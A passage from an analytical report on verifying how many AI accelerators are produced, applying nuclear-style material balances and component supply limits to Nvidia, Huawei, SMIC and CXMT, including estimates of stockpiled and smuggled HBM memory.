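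A separate bill would give people who report smuggling 10 to 30 percent of the resulting fines. It had passed the Senate and was awaiting a House vote when *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* was published. Employees may know that a shipment's papers are false long before an inspector could find out.

Rules that BIS issued in January 2026 allow it to consider licensed sales to China, including those of Nvidia's H200, case by case. The rules require checks on the customer and testing by an independent party in the United States. Case-by-case approval was still the policy in early December, but Eastland reports that Nvidia had stopped selling the H200 under these licences. If the tester recorded serial numbers, the testing could give BIS an independent list of the chips that left the country. After delivery, BIS would still need the customer's records or an inspection in China to find out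 whether the buyer still had the chips.

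## Balancing the counts across stages

Before an accelerator is sold, every part passes through plants that count what comes in and what goes out, and those counts should add up. They are useful to a verifier because, after the sale, the only people who know where the accelerator went may be the ones hiding it. The verifier can check the counts within one plant or compare them across several. The counts will differ somewhat even when everyone is honest, so the verifier also needs to know how large a difference is worth investigating.

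### The balance at one plant

A material balance compares the stock a plant should have with the stock it actually has:

opening stock + receipts − shipments − scrap − closing stock = unexplained difference

Suppose a packaging plant starts a quarter with 40,000 memory stacks and receives 800,000 more. It ships 95,000 of Nvidia's B300 accelerators, which contain 760,000 stacks, and scraps 3,000 failed packages containing another 24,000. It should have 56,000 stacks left, including those in half-finished packages. If inspectors find only 54,000, the unexplained difference is 2,000 stacks, enough for 250 accelerators. The inspectors have to count the closing stock themselves, because otherwise they would only be comparing the plant's books with each other.

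The formula comes from nuclear accounting. The International Atomic Energy Agency, or IAEA, which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, calls the result "material unaccounted for", or MUF. A negative result means the plant has more material than its records account for. In a packaging plant, that could be a sign of unrecorded deliveries.

Scrap is the easiest term to falsify. If the plant in the example wrote off 26,000 stacks instead of 24,000, the difference would disappear. The IAEA calls such entries "MUF tuners", because an operator can use unverified discards to set the difference to any value. Understating a yield has the same effect. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, suggests that governments buy broken AI chips and certify their destruction, so that nobody can repair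 and use them in an unmonitored facility.

A balance also misses parts that are never recorded, because unrecorded memory stacks that leave in unrecorded accelerators don't change any term in the formula. The verifier would need the memory maker's delivery records to detect them.

The same formula works for a whole country's accelerators, but the opening stock is hard to establish because nobody counted the chips as they arrived. The treaty proposal would start with several years of sales records from manufacturers and distributors. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) similarly suggests a "census" of existing chips based on chip makers' records and any government registries. An error in the opening stock would carry over into every later balance until someone physically counted the chips.

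### The smallest-input limit

Counts from different plants can be combined into an upper limit on production:

accelerators ≤ smallest of (good dies ÷ dies per package, stacks ÷ stacks per package, packaging capacity) × packaging yield

Packaging capacity here means the number of packages the plants can start in the period. The counts of dies and stacks include any left over from earlier periods.

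Suppose a designer has 3 million good dies, 10.4 million memory stacks and enough packaging capacity to start 1.4 million packages. A B300 needs two dies and eight stacks, so the dies are enough for 1.5 million packages and the memory for 1.3 million. Memory is therefore the limiting input, and with a packaging yield of 95 percent, the designer can make at most 1,235,000 accelerators.

Now suppose it declares only 1 million. At that yield it would have used about 8.4 million stacks, so almost 2 million should still be in storage. The verifier can ask to see them. If they aren't there, someone may have used them to make up to 235,000 undeclared accelerators.

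The limit is only as accurate as the count of the scarcest input. In this example, 400,000 of the dies could be missing without changing the limit, but every eight missing memory stacks would lower it by almost one accelerator. A verifier with few inspectors should therefore send them to the memory makers first.

The scarcest input can change within a year. Epoch AI found that packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, and memory for the rest of 2025. By the last quarter of 2025, the four largest American designers no longer filled TSMC's CoWoS lines, but they were using 97 percent of the world's high-bandwidth memory. Throughout this period, total wafer production would have given only a very loose limit on the number of accelerators, because they took only about a tenth of the advanced wafers. A verifier has to count the wafers of each accelerator design separately to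 get a useful figure for logic dies.

When two products use the same parts, the limit applies to them jointly. Nvidia's H200 has six 24 GB memory stacks and its B200 has eight, so the stacks available must be at least 6 × the number of H200s + 8 × the number of B200s. The Washington think tank IFP used this relationship to argue that making 100,000 H200s for China could delay about 75,000 B200s. Misreporting the split between products can therefore hide some accelerators from a verifier, even if the reported total number of stacks is correct.

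The limit also fails if a plant is missing from the count. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that a covert factory can't make frontier AI chips today, because a factory capable of making them would be too large and complex to build in secret. The more likely gaps are therefore unrecorded output from known factories and old stocks of parts.

### Time lags and work in progress

The lag of roughly 8 weeks between packaging and sale can make counts differ even when they are reported honestly. To allow for this lag, Epoch AI assigns two-thirds of the memory in a quarter's sales to the previous quarter and one-third to the same quarter.

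Suppose memory makers deliver 10 million stacks in the spring and 11 million in the summer. On Epoch AI's assumption, the accelerators sold in the summer contain about 10.3 million stacks. A verifier who compared summer deliveries with summer sales would wrongly conclude that almost 670,000 stacks were missing, enough for 83,000 B300s.

Work in progress has a similar effect. A packaging line that starts 100,000 packages a week and takes 8 weeks to finish each one has 800,000 unfinished packages. If a new test adds a week, that number rises to 900,000, and shipments fall short by 100,000 packages while the line adjusts. The shortfall is about 8 percent of a quarter's production but only 2 percent of a year's. Annual balances are therefore more reliable than quarterly ones, but they take longer to reveal cheating.

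Finished accelerators can also sit in storage. Reuters reported that Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025, many of them probably intended for Chinese customers. Earlier that year, American restrictions left the company with an estimated 600,000 to 700,000 H20s that it could not sell. All of these chips had used dies, memory and packaging capacity, but a count based on sales would not have included them.

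Correcting for such stocks can introduce the opposite error, double counting. AMD wrote down $800 million of its MI308X accelerators in 2025, then sold some of them after the government granted licences. Epoch AI had counted the whole batch when AMD made the chips, so it had to remove the later sales from its count.

### Epoch AI's component model

Epoch AI has made the best public attempt at this kind of comparison, covering Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon from the start of 2024 to the end of 2025. It first estimates how many accelerators each company made, then works out how many wafers and how much memory and packaging those accelerators needed, and compares the results with estimates of world supply.

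To get from accelerators to wafers, it runs the production process backwards:

logic wafers = accelerators ÷ (accelerators' worth of dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)

The formula includes packaging yield because a failed package destroys the dies inside it. A similar formula gives the number of packaging wafers.

| Component | How Epoch AI estimates supply | Assumed time before sale | Four designers' share in 2025 |
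|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced logic wafers | TSMC's revenue ÷ price per wafer ÷ TSMC's share of capacity | 10 weeks (range 8–14) | About 10% |
| CoWoS packaging | Interpolation between analysts' year-end figures | 8 weeks (range 6–10) | About 87% |
| High-bandwidth memory | A supplier's memory revenue ÷ its market share | 8 weeks (range 8–16) | About 90% by value |

For logic, TSMC reports how much of its wafer revenue comes from each generation of technology. In the last quarter of 2025 it earned $8.01 billion from 3-nanometre wafers. Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 each, which gives 400,000 wafers. SemiAnalysis estimated 385,000 for the same quarter. Epoch AI's figures were 4 to 13 percent higher than SemiAnalysis's in all four quarters of 2025, and Epoch AI suggests the average price may have been above $20,000 at times.

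Nearly every number in the model is uncertain, so Epoch AI uses a Monte Carlo simulation. The simulation picks a value for each uncertain quantity, such as a yield or a wafer price, from a range of plausible values and calculates the result. It does this 10,000 times. The middle result is the estimate, and the range of the central 90 percent of results is the margin of uncertainty. Digital Today reported Epoch AI's estimate that memory made up 63 percent of component costs in the last quarter of 2025. The range was 60 to 67 percent when only memory costs varied, and 54 to 73 percent when all component costs varied.

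In its summary analysis of 2025, Epoch AI drew each quantity independently, so the errors partly cancel. For example, a wafer price that is too high makes the designers' share of logic look too large, while a yield that is too high in the same draw makes it look smaller. But if analysts tend to overestimate several yields at once, the true uncertainty is larger than the simulation's range.

The time lag alone can change a result noticeably. The same analysis put the four designers' share of advanced logic at 12 percent instead of 10. It assumed that logic dies came 16 weeks before sale, so it compared the chips with an earlier, smaller supply of 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers, while the newer dataset's quarterly figures total about 3.8 million for 2025. Both percentages correspond to roughly 400,000 wafers. Epoch AI gives another lag, 12 weeks, in the dataset's FAQ.

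The supply left after subtracting the four designers' use goes into a row called "Other". That row held 36 percent of the world's high-bandwidth memory in the last quarter of 2024, or about $2.65 billion, and 15 percent in the next quarter. Epoch AI links the peak to Chinese companies' purchases ahead of the American memory controls. But the row also includes other designers' purchases, unused capacity, stocks held by suppliers, and errors in the model.

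A remainder is sensitive to errors in the totals. Epoch AI estimated the memory market at $11.2 billion in the last quarter of 2025 and attributed 97 percent of it to the four designers, which leaves about $340 million. If the market was 5 percent larger, the remainder would be about $900 million. In about 5 percent of the simulations for 2025 as a whole, the four designers used more memory than the world supplied. Unless they drew on older stocks, some of the inputs in those simulations must be wrong.

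Epoch AI compared its results with other analysts' estimates, and many agree closely. JP Morgan estimated that Nvidia used 192,000 CoWoS wafers in 2024, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 187,000. For Google's chips in 2025, JP Morgan's estimate of 96,000 wafers is almost a fifth above Epoch AI's 81,000, perhaps because JP Morgan's figure includes other chips made through Google's partner Broadcom. The checks are not fully independent, because SemiWiki, a trade website, supplied some of the CoWoS capacity figures used in the model and some of the figures used to check its results.

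Epoch AI makes these estimates without access to TSMC's wafer records, the memory makers' delivery lists or a count of the stocks in Nvidia's warehouses. It therefore has to assume some figures that an auditor could look up, such as the share of Nvidia's unfinished chips that had reached packaging by January 2026. It puts that share at about 70 percent, whereas its summary analysis had assumed half.

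### How large a difference matters

Suppose a verifier estimates a year's production from the die count, with an error of 1 percent, and again from the memory count, with an error of 2 percent. Each error is a standard deviation, so the estimate will fall within that distance of the truth about two-thirds of the time. If the errors are independent, the difference between the two estimates has an error of

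√(1² + 2²) = √5 ≈ 2.2 percent

For 10 million accelerators, that is about 220,000 units, so a difference of 150,000 between the two estimates would give the verifier no reason to suspect anyone.

Improving the less accurate count reduces the combined error most. Halving the error in the memory count would reduce the combined error from 2.2 to 1.4 percent, while halving the error in the die count would reduce it only to 2.1 percent.

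More measurements help only if the errors are random. With four quarterly comparisons of 2.5 million accelerators each, random errors would partly cancel, leaving an uncertainty of about 110,000 accelerators for the year. If the verifier used the same wrong yield every quarter, the errors would add up instead. And if an error raised the die and memory estimates equally, comparing them would not reveal it.

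The verifier must also choose an alarm threshold, the difference above which it starts an investigation. If it accepts a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the threshold in this example is 1.645 standard deviations, or about 370,000 accelerators. A party that hid 400,000, the size of the secret stock in the earlier treaty example, would set off the alarm only slightly more than half the time. The hidden number would have to be 3.29 standard deviations, or about 740,000, for the verifier to have a 95 percent chance of detecting it.

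A higher threshold prevents more false accusations but misses more cheating. The IAEA traditionally uses two or three standard deviations. At three, the verifier would almost never accuse an honest party, but it would detect the 400,000 hidden accelerators only about 11 percent of the time. To detect them reliably at two standard deviations, the verifier would have to reduce the combined error to 1.2 percent. If the error in the die count stayed at 1 percent, the error in the memory count would have to fall from 2 percent to about 0.7 percent.

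Serial numbers can avoid most of this uncertainty. If the memory makers and packagers both list the serial numbers of their stacks, the verifier can match the two lists. Ten million B300s contain 80 million stacks. If one record in 100,000 were wrong, 800 stacks would fail to match, enough for 100 accelerators. The verifier would also know which stacks they were and could ask the last company that had each one to present it. With estimated totals, it would know only that some stacks might be missing.

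### The comparison with nuclear accounting

Nuclear inspectors deal with both situations. Some nuclear material comes in separate items that inspectors can count, such as the fuel assemblies in a reactor. For these items, the IAEA expects the unexplained difference to be zero, and investigates if it isn't. Other plants handle material in bulk, as powders and liquids that operators have to measure, so a small difference is normal. The IAEA expects an uncertainty of 0.2 percent for a uranium enrichment plant, 1 percent for a plant that separates plutonium from used fuel, 4 percent for stored scrap, and 25 percent for stored waste.

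Even a 1 percent error can be far too large. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman, 2005) describes a 1990 calculation by Marvin Miller of MIT for a Japanese plant at Rokkasho, designed to separate about 7,500 kg of plutonium a year. Miller multiplied that amount by the 1 percent error and by 3.29, as in the accelerator example. He found that about 246 kg would have to go missing in a year before the accounts could reliably reveal it, which is enough for more than 30 bombs at the IAEA's figure of roughly 8 kg each.

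An alarm may also take years to resolve. At a fuel plant in Tokai, Japan, the unexplained difference had reached about 69 kg of plutonium by 1994. The operator attributed it to powder stuck in the equipment, but the instruments could not measure the powder accurately enough to rule out a diversion. The operator spent $100 million on cleaning and replacing equipment and had reduced the difference to less than 10 kg by late 1996.

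In another of Lyman's cases, material accounting did reveal a real loss. A pipe at Britain's Thorp reprocessing plant leaked liquid containing about 190 kg of plutonium. The first warning was a discrepancy in the material accounts in March 2005, about eight months after the leak began. If a verifier took that long to notice missing accelerators, the new owner could already have used them to train a model.

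Like nuclear fuel assemblies, accelerators and the wafers, dies, memory stacks and packages that go into them can be counted as separate objects. Plutonium powder has to be measured, and some of it gets stuck in pipes, so a plant's operator doesn't know exactly how much it has. TSMC can usually look up how many dies passed a test, so a chip verifier needs access to records more than it needs better instruments.

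In other ways, chips are harder to account for than plutonium. Inspectors can base their target on the amount of plutonium in a bomb, but no particular number of accelerators makes a stock dangerous. Negotiators would have to choose a number and revise it as new models became more powerful. The number of "good" dies can also rise whenever a designer lowers its standard for which ones to sell.

Nuclear inspectors also have better ways to look for material that never entered the accounts. They can wipe surfaces in a building and analyse uranium or plutonium particles a few micrometres across, which may reveal what people did there. Moving accelerators leaves no comparable trace.

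The legal position is different too. Countries with IAEA safeguards have agreed to keep nuclear accounts in a set form, take physical inventories and admit inspectors. Chip companies keep records for their own purposes and have no such duty to a foreign verifier. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, still considers the IAEA a good model for one aspect of chip verification, arguing that governance hardware need not make tampering impossible as long as tampering leaves evidence inspectors can find.

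## Smuggled and stockpiled memory: counting the accelerators made in China

Balancing the counts works best when the foundry, the memory makers and the packager are independent of the designer and will share their records. The suppliers of accelerators made in China meet neither condition. Huawei, the country's largest designer, now gets most of its logic dies from SMIC, and Chinese companies package them and are beginning to supply the memory. All of these companies answer to the same government. TSMC and Samsung, whose parts went into earlier Huawei accelerators, could confirm what they sold in 2024 but not what Huawei did with it.

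Visiting the factories is difficult too. A 2026 report by the House Select Committee on China quotes a letter from members of Congress, which says that checks on foreign chipmaking equipment in China need advance permission, can take weeks or months to arrange, and take place under escort by Chinese security personnel. Huawei says that its new Ascend 950 accelerators use memory of its own design, but it has not said where or how the memory is made, according to *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites*, a Reuters report in The Standard.

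As a result, outside estimates differ widely. The House committee cites US officials who thought Huawei could make no more than about 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025. SemiAnalysis put that year's shipments at 805,000, and Epoch AI estimates 800,000. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million accelerators, or about 880,000 H100-equivalents. That is less than 4 percent of the computing power Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship, but it would almost use up a national limit of a million H100-equivalents.

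### Memory bought before the American control

SemiAnalysis reported in September 2025 that Samsung had sent China 11.4 million memory stacks, including 7 million in the few weeks of December 2024 before exporters had to comply with the American control. It put the total from all suppliers and routes at 13 million. AI Frontiers also gives a total of 13 million but attributes all of it to Samsung, with 7 million stacks sent in those weeks and 6 million earlier. Epoch AI uses 13 million too. Neither AI Frontiers nor Epoch AI describes doing its own count, so the three totals may all come from one estimate.

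A different source provides one rough check on Epoch AI's assumption that Huawei got 80 percent of the 13 million stacks, or 10.4 million. Early in 2025, sources told CSIS that Huawei believed its stored memory would last a full year, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Acquired Over 2 Million AI Chip Dies Manufactured by TSMC* (2025). The 805,000 accelerators in SemiAnalysis's estimate for 2025 would have needed 7 to 8 million stacks, depending on how many packages failed. Epoch AI's figure is compatible with the sources' description, but a stock of 8 million would fit it just as well.

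Samsung's delivery records could establish the total, but they might not identify the final owner. SemiAnalysis says Samsung sold the memory to Chinese customers who passed it on to Huawei, and CSIS suggests that some of the buyers may have been shell companies. If so, Samsung's records would have the same weakness as TSMC's records of the Sophgo order.

### Memory obtained since the control

Epoch AI estimates later smuggling from the monthly revenue of CoAsia and Faraday, two companies that allegedly helped move restricted Samsung memory to China. It treats any revenue above their normal level as sales of smuggled memory, converts it to gigabytes at an assumed $15 per GB, and assigns 80 percent to Huawei. This gives enough memory for about 150,000 Ascend 910Cs in 2025 and 80,000 of the newer Ascend 950DTs in 2026. The 2025 figure corresponds to roughly 1.5 million 16 GB stacks, about a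 ninth of the earlier stockpile.

Epoch AI calls this estimate highly speculative. The extra revenue could have come from legitimate sales, and a smuggler who uses a private company publishes no revenue. The assumed price is another weakness. A Shenzhen broker told The Information that an HBM3E stack sold for several hundred dollars in 2025 and about $4,000 a year later, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI chip smugglers exploit trade control loophole to bring banned HBM*. For a 36 GB stack, $4,000 is about $111 per GB. An analyst who assumed $15 when the seller charged $111 would overestimate the quantity about sevenfold. Distributors at the start of the chain probably charge much less than the final price, so the real error would be smaller.

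SemiAnalysis thought in September 2025 that these two companies had stopped selling restricted memory, because their revenue had returned to normal, but it warned that there could be other sources. By June 2026 its analysts believed that Chinese companies were still obtaining foreign HBM3 through third countries. *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie, Patel and colleagues, 2026) cites conversations with people in the industry for this claim and gives no quantity.

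Some stacks enter China inside other products, and workshops there recover them for reuse, damaging many. Brokers also sell memory from old Nvidia accelerators and surplus stock from cancelled projects, according to *The Information раскрыло схему контрабанды запрещённых HBM-микросхем в Китай* (2026), a Russian summary of The Information's investigation. A recovered stack can be in two accelerators at different times, so a verifier who adds up the memory in every accelerator ever made would count it twice unless someone also reports that the older accelerator no longer exists.

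The same summary says that South Korean customs officers had found about $560 million of trade violations by May 2026, more than in all of 2025. About a third of that value was in strategic goods, including chips. If that third were all memory, it would amount to about 370,000 stacks at $500 each, or fewer than 50,000 at $4,000 each. Officers find only part of what smugglers move, so the number smuggled could be higher than either estimate. The investigation found no evidence that Samsung or SK hynix supplies Huawei directly, and SK hynix says it stopped doing so after the American restrictions of 2020.

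### How much memory China can make

CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, is also the country's main prospect for domestic HBM. In September 2025 SemiAnalysis expected CXMT to make about 2 million stacks in 2026. In February 2026 AI Frontiers estimated that all Chinese makers together would produce about 7 million "dies", enough for 600,000 accelerators. "Dies" must be a slip for "stacks", since that many accelerators would need about 7 million stacks. With eight memory dies in each stack, 7 million dies would make only 875,000 stacks, enough for about 77,000 accelerators.

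Later estimates start from wafers. Wang and colleagues compared their model with the documents CXMT filed for its stock-market listing and concluded that CXMT was using about 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025 and would use almost 30,000 by the end of 2026. They assume that 35 percent of the memory dies work and 70 percent of the stacks survive assembly, so about a quarter of the dies end up in a good stack.

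Assumptions about timing affect the estimate more than assumptions about yield. Epoch AI assumes that CXMT reaches 30,000 wafers a month only in December, and that it takes five months to get from the start of a wafer to a finished accelerator. Accelerators completed in 2026 would then contain memory from wafers started between August 2025 and July 2026. If production rises steadily, that is about 100,000 wafers. With room for 520 dies on each wafer and eight layers in each stack, they would produce about 1.6 million stacks. Assuming 30,000 wafers a month for the whole year would give 5.7 million. Epoch AI says that its timing assumptions together reduce its estimate of Huawei's output from domestic memory by a factor of four.

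In May 2026, Newsquawk's *China's CXMT plans to mass-produce 12-high HBM next year* relayed a Korean report that CXMT was converting about 20 percent of its DRAM output to HBM. The blog post *YMTC and CXMT are pouring memory capacity into the price spike* (Borecraft, 2026) puts this share at roughly 60,000 wafers, twice what Wang and colleagues expect at the end of the year.

| Source | Estimate for 2026 | Stacks |
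|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis, September 2025 | CXMT's HBM output | About 2 million |
| AI Frontiers, February 2026 | Output of all Chinese makers | About 7 million |
| Borecraft, May 2026 | 60,000 CXMT wafers a month | About 11.5 million, if sustained all year |
| Wang and colleagues, June 2026 | CXMT's wafers rising from 5,000 to almost 30,000 a month | About 1.6 million, with Epoch AI's timing |
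| Epoch AI, 2026 | Memory for 240,000 Ascend 950DTs from CXMT and the smaller maker XMC | About 1.2 million for Huawei, or 1.5 million with other buyers |

The stack counts in the last three rows are converted from other units. The conversions from wafers use Wang and colleagues' yields. The last row assumes four stacks per 950DT and the 80 percent packaging yield that Epoch AI uses for Huawei's older accelerators.

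News from the second half of the year favours the lower estimates, and some of it suggests that even they are too high. CXMT had reportedly delayed its HBM3 to the second half of 2026 (Mujtaba, *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock*). In October, Reuters sources said that only 20 to 30 percent of CXMT's newer HBM3E was usable, compared with about 70 percent at SK hynix. They also said that limited production would begin within two months (The Standard, *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*). In November, Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026) still found no Chinese manufacturer able to produce HBM in volume. It also found no confirmed production at XMC, whose output is a tenth of CXMT's in Epoch AI's model.

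### How many logic dies SMIC can make

Analysts' estimates of SMIC's capacity differ by more than a factor of two. TrendForce reports that CSIS's sources put it at 20,000 wafers a month for the 7-nanometre process. SemiAnalysis estimated 45,000 wafers a month for that process and more advanced ones at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026.

If SMIC made only Ascend 910C dies, at about 80 per wafer, this capacity and CSIS's 20 percent yield would give 3.8 million working dies a year. With SemiAnalysis's 60,000 wafers a month and a 40 percent yield, the total would be 23 million. But SMIC also makes phone processors on these lines, and SemiAnalysis says Ascend dies take up a fairly small part of the capacity. It also says 20,000 wafers a month would be enough for "millions of Ascend die per month". Millions per year would be plausible for the 910C, but millions per month can't be right,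 because 20,000 wafers have room for only 1.6 million of its dies even if none fail.

Huawei needs far less than these maximums. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 includes 1.07 million accelerators of the 950 series, each with two dies of about 400 mm². At an 80 percent packaging yield, Huawei would need 2.7 million working dies. By the dies-per-wafer formula, a wafer holds about 143 dies of that size, so even at a 20 percent yield SMIC would have to process only about 7,800 wafers a month, well under half of the lower capacity estimate. Huawei probably chose smaller dies than the 910C's to improve the yield, and they also leave SMIC more room to expand.

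The House committee's report, by contrast, says that SMIC has yet to produce advanced logic chips "at production volume". "Advanced" may refer only to 5-nanometre chips, which the report elsewhere says China cannot make at scale. If the word also covers 7-nanometre chips, the report conflicts with the other estimates.

### The limit for the Ascend 910C

An Ascend 910C contains two logic dies and eight memory stacks, so if packaging capacity is not the bottleneck, the smallest-input limit becomes

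accelerators ≤ smaller of (dies ÷ 2, stacks ÷ 8) × packaging yield

Samsung reportedly delivered 7 million memory stacks in December 2024, and TSMC made 2 million dies for what it believed was another customer. AI Frontiers assumes that 70 percent of packages work. The stacks are enough for 875,000 packages, or 612,500 working accelerators, and the dies are enough for 1 million packages, or 700,000 working accelerators. Memory therefore limits the total to about 610,000. AI Frontiers does the same calculation for domestic memory in 2026, which by coincidence it also puts at 7 million stacks.

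Each additional million stacks would be enough for 87,500 more accelerators (1,000,000 ÷ 8 × 0.7). With 2 million dies, however, only the first additional million would let Huawei make more accelerators, because 8 million stacks and 2 million dies are each enough for 700,000. Beyond that, Huawei would have no dies to use with the extra memory.

| Stacks | Logic dies | Limit from memory | Limit from dies | Scarcer input |
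|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | 2 million | 612,500 | 700,000 | Memory |
| 8 million | 2 million | 700,000 | 700,000 | Equal |
| 13 million | 2 million | 1,137,500 | 700,000 | Dies |
| 13 million | 2.9 million | 1,137,500 | 1,015,000 | Dies |
| 13 million | 5.4 million | 1,137,500 | 1,890,000 | Memory |

The 2.9 million dies are SemiAnalysis's higher estimate of TSMC's production. The last row adds about 2.5 million dies from SMIC, which follows from SemiAnalysis's forecast that SMIC would make enough for 1 million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs in 2025. The older 910B has one die and four stacks, the same ratio as the 910C, so making some of each doesn't change which part runs out first.

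The 70 percent packaging yield is uncertain. Epoch AI uses 80 percent. TrendForce's summary of the CSIS study says that about 75 percent of 910Cs "have completed the advanced packaging process", which could refer to the yield or to the share packaged so far. SemiAnalysis says that 13 million stacks are enough for 1.6 million 910Cs, which is true only if every package works. AI Frontiers repeats the 1.6 million figure, although the yield it uses would reduce it to 1.1 million.

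### How an old stock can mislead a verifier

In early 2025, logic dies were so scarce that a verifier who had missed a few million stacks might still have calculated the right limit. The same mistake became more serious as SMIC's output grew, because once dies are plentiful, each million unseen stacks allows 87,500 more accelerators. A verifier therefore can't dismiss a hidden stock just because Huawei lacks some other part today, and has to watch whether the supply of that part is growing.

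A stockpile also makes a year's deliveries an unreliable guide to that year's production. On Epoch AI's figures, a verifier who had perfect records of the memory that CXMT and XMC delivered to Huawei in 2026, but knew nothing about earlier purchases, would expect 240,000 accelerators. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 750,000 with high-bandwidth memory, because stockpiled and smuggled stacks supply another 510,000. A verifier who saw millions of stacks arrive in December 2024 might have made the opposite error and expected the accelerators to follow within months, when Huawei in fact used the stacks over about two years.

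Small changes in assumptions greatly alter estimates of the remaining stockpile. Epoch AI starts with Huawei's presumed 10.4 million stacks and subtracts the 6.1 million in about 300,000 finished 910Bs and 610,000 finished 910Cs, plus another 1.5 million lost in failed packages. That leaves 2.8 million at the start of 2026, enough for 280,000 more 910Cs. The number would fall to 150,000 if the packaging yield had been 70 percent instead of 80, or rise to 410,000 if Huawei had received 90 percent of the stockpile instead of 80. Epoch AI also assumes that Huawei used memory smuggled in 2025, enough for 150,000 accelerators, in place of stockpiled memory, which raises its estimate for 2026 from 280,000 to 430,000.

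The other half of Epoch AI's total for 2026, 750,000 Ascend 950PRs, might not appear in a count of HBM stacks. The 950PR is designed for the part of AI work that depends least on memory speed, and Epoch AI thinks it uses something close to LPDDR, the cheaper memory found in phones. Its evidence is the chip's data rate, which is half that of the 910C, and a purported photograph in which the memory sits too far from the logic dies to be HBM. But Huawei calls the memory a proprietary form of HBM, and Tom's Hardware lists a card built on the 950PR as having 112 GB of HBM. If Epoch AI is right, counting only HBM would miss half of Huawei's production, and a verifier would have to count logic dies as well.

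Memory records could become more scattered in 2027. Huawei has told some customers that its next accelerator, the Ascend 960DT, will largely use Samsung and SK hynix memory, which customers can supply themselves, according to the Russian summary of The Information's report. If many customers do this, Huawei's purchase records will cover few of the memory stacks in its own products. The packaging plant would still receive the stacks, so its records would become the most useful in the supply chain.

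### Taking accelerators apart

A teardown can show who made the parts without Huawei's help. Epoch AI cites a teardown of the 910C that found Korean memory alongside the TSMC dies. Analysts can also measure the dies and count the memory stacks, which gives a verifier the conversion factors for the limit.

Analysts can infer very little about a production run from one teardown. If they open 20 randomly chosen units and find foreign memory in all of them, they can be 95 percent confident that at least 86 percent of all units contain it, because with a lower share the chance of 20 out of 20 would be below 5 percent (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). With a single unit, they could be equally confident only that at least 5 percent do. In practice, analysts take whatever units they can buy, and these may all come from one early batch. To track a shift from foreign to domestic memory, they would need units from several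 dates and customers.

### Counting the machines that make the chips

A factory needs a certain number of machines for each production step, so the equipment it buys limits how many wafers it can process. Much of this equipment comes from a few foreign companies that publish their sales by country. The House Select Committee on China found that China spent $38 billion on their products and services in 2024. Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei's network of chip factories would buy $7.3 billion of foreign equipment that year, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer.

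Connecting a machine to a particular factory is harder. Patel and colleagues describe two SMIC plants joined by an overhead track that carries wafers between them. One is under American restrictions and the other can import equipment freely. They argue that outsiders should treat all Chinese chip factories as interchangeable, because companies can move machines after delivery. Satellite images can show a new building next to a restricted one but not the machines inside.

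Stockpiles complicate the tracking of machines just as they do memory. CXMT has probably bought enough equipment to make HBM through 2026 or 2027, according to an analysis cited by AI Frontiers, so a fall in imports would not mean a fall in production. Machines from Chinese toolmakers such as Naura and AMEC are also replacing some foreign ones, and these domestic sales don't appear in customs data. Spare parts and repairs provide evidence for longer, because advanced machines need constant upkeep. But the House committee cites a Financial Times report that Chinese factories were upgrading older ASML machines with second-hand components and outside engineers.

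Equipment sales are more useful for early warning. The Dutch company Besi makes machines that bond chips directly on top of each other, a technique Huawei plans to use in its accelerators from 2030. Epoch AI notes that China's share of Besi's sales rose from about 27 percent in the first half of 2025 to 45 percent in the last quarter. It calls the signal noisy, and the same machines can make many other products.

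### Company accounts and sales to customers

CXMT's accounts limit how much HBM it can have sold. Wang and colleagues report that conventional memory brought in roughly 99 percent of its 2025 revenue of about $8.6 billion. If the remaining 1 percent, or $86 million, had all come from HBM at $15 per GB, CXMT would have sold about 240,000 stacks of 24 GB. The listing documents do not mention HBM among the projects that the new shares will fund, but this is weak evidence because a company that fears American sanctions has good reason to leave such a project out.

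Huawei's sales plans are another source, but analysts can easily count them twice. Epoch AI notes that its total of 1.5 million accelerators matches a Wall Street Journal report of how many Huawei expected to ship. But half of that total, 750,000 units of the 950PR, also comes from a press report of Huawei's plans. The match would be stronger evidence if Epoch AI had estimated the 950PR figure from deliveries of memory or dies.

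Rising prices support the view that memory is the scarcest input. Huawei raised the quoted price of its 950DT by 20 to 50 percent in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan, according to the Reuters report in The Standard. Other Chinese designers also raised their prices. But we can't calculate the number of accelerators from prices, because prices also depend on demand.

Large orders can be checked against the parts they would need. The AI company DeepSeek has announced it will install 160,000 950DTs at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to OhmyNews's *화웨이·딥시크가 정의하는 '차세대 데이터센터'* (2026). That is half the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. At four memory stacks each and an 80 percent packaging yield, the order would require 800,000 stacks, two-thirds of Huawei's estimated domestic supply for the year.

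The version of the 950DT that DeepSeek receives would also help show where its memory came from. Epoch AI expects the first units to have 96 GB of memory in 8-layer stacks, because CXMT has trouble making taller ones. Huawei also lists a 144 GB version, which needs 12-layer stacks. If large numbers of the 144 GB units reach Inner Mongolia soon, either CXMT has solved its production problems faster than analysts expected or the memory came from abroad, and opening a few units could show which.

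## Inspecting the factories

Outsiders can only estimate SMIC's capacity, but an inspector who watched its factory gates could determine it within a few months. No treaty provides for such inspections, but researchers have published proposals for them since 2023, usually as part of a larger plan for checking what AI developers do with their chips.

### What the proposals ask for

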